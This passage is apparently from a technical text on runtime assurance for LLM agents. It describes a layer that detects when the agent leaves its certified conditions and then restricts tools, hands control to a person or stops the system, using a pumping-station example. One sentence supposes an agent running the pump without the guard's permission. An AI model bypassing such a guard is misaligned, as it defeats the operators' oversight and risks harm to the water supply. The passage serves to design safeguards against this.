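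For LLM agents, Bensalem and colleagues propose a separate layer that checks whether the world is still within the conditions for which engineers certified the agent. Outside those conditions, the guarantees of the layers below no longer apply, and this layer can block part of the plan, hand control to a person or put the system into a minimal-risk condition. It can also reduce the agent's freedom in stages, by removing tools or shortening the time before the next checkpoint. How to preserve guarantees as conditions drift is one of the open problems they list.

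A fallback must not depend on the assumption that has failed. If the agent has found a way to run the pump without the guard's permission, another command through the guard may not stop it, but a switch on the power supply can. The fallback therefore needs its own invariant, proved in a world model without the broken assumption. Handing control of an unattended station to a person may take days, so the station must also stay safe until then.

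The operator cannot rely on the old proof after repairing the fault, because the unexpected event may have left the station outside the invariant, and the world model may have changed. The operator has to treat the current state as a new starting state and repeat the five checks. If the true deficit is already 11 million litres, the first check fails, and the station has to let the aquifer recover before it can pump under the old limit again.
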